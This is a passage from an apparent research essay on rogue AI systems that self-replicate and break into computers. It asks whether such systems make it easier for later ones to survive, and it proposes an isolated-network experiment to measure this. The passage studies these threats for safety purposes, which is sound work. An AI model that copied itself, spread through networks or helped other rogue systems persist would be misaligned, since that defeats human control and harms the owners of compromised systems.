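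Researchers haven't directly tested whether rogue AI systems could make it easier for others to survive. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), for instance, lists self-replication and collusion as separate risks. Air's chain of copies comes closest to a test, but each copy was the same model, and the previous copy didn't make the next computer easier to break into.

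Counting rogue systems wouldn't show whether they help one another survive, just as counting introduced species doesn't show whether those species do. If models keep improving and companies keep releasing more agents, *p* and *A* will both rise, and the count could accelerate even if *b* is zero. The Opus models, for example, improved in Air's tests without help from any rogue system.

An experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers could let one model spread through an isolated network with working defences, remove it, and then release a different model both there and on an identical network that had never been attacked. If the second model did better on the network that had been attacked, the first had helped it on balance. Repeating this with a third and a fourth model would show whether the help accumulates. The defenders would have to be free to respond as they normally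 would, or the experiment would measure *h* but miss much of *d*.
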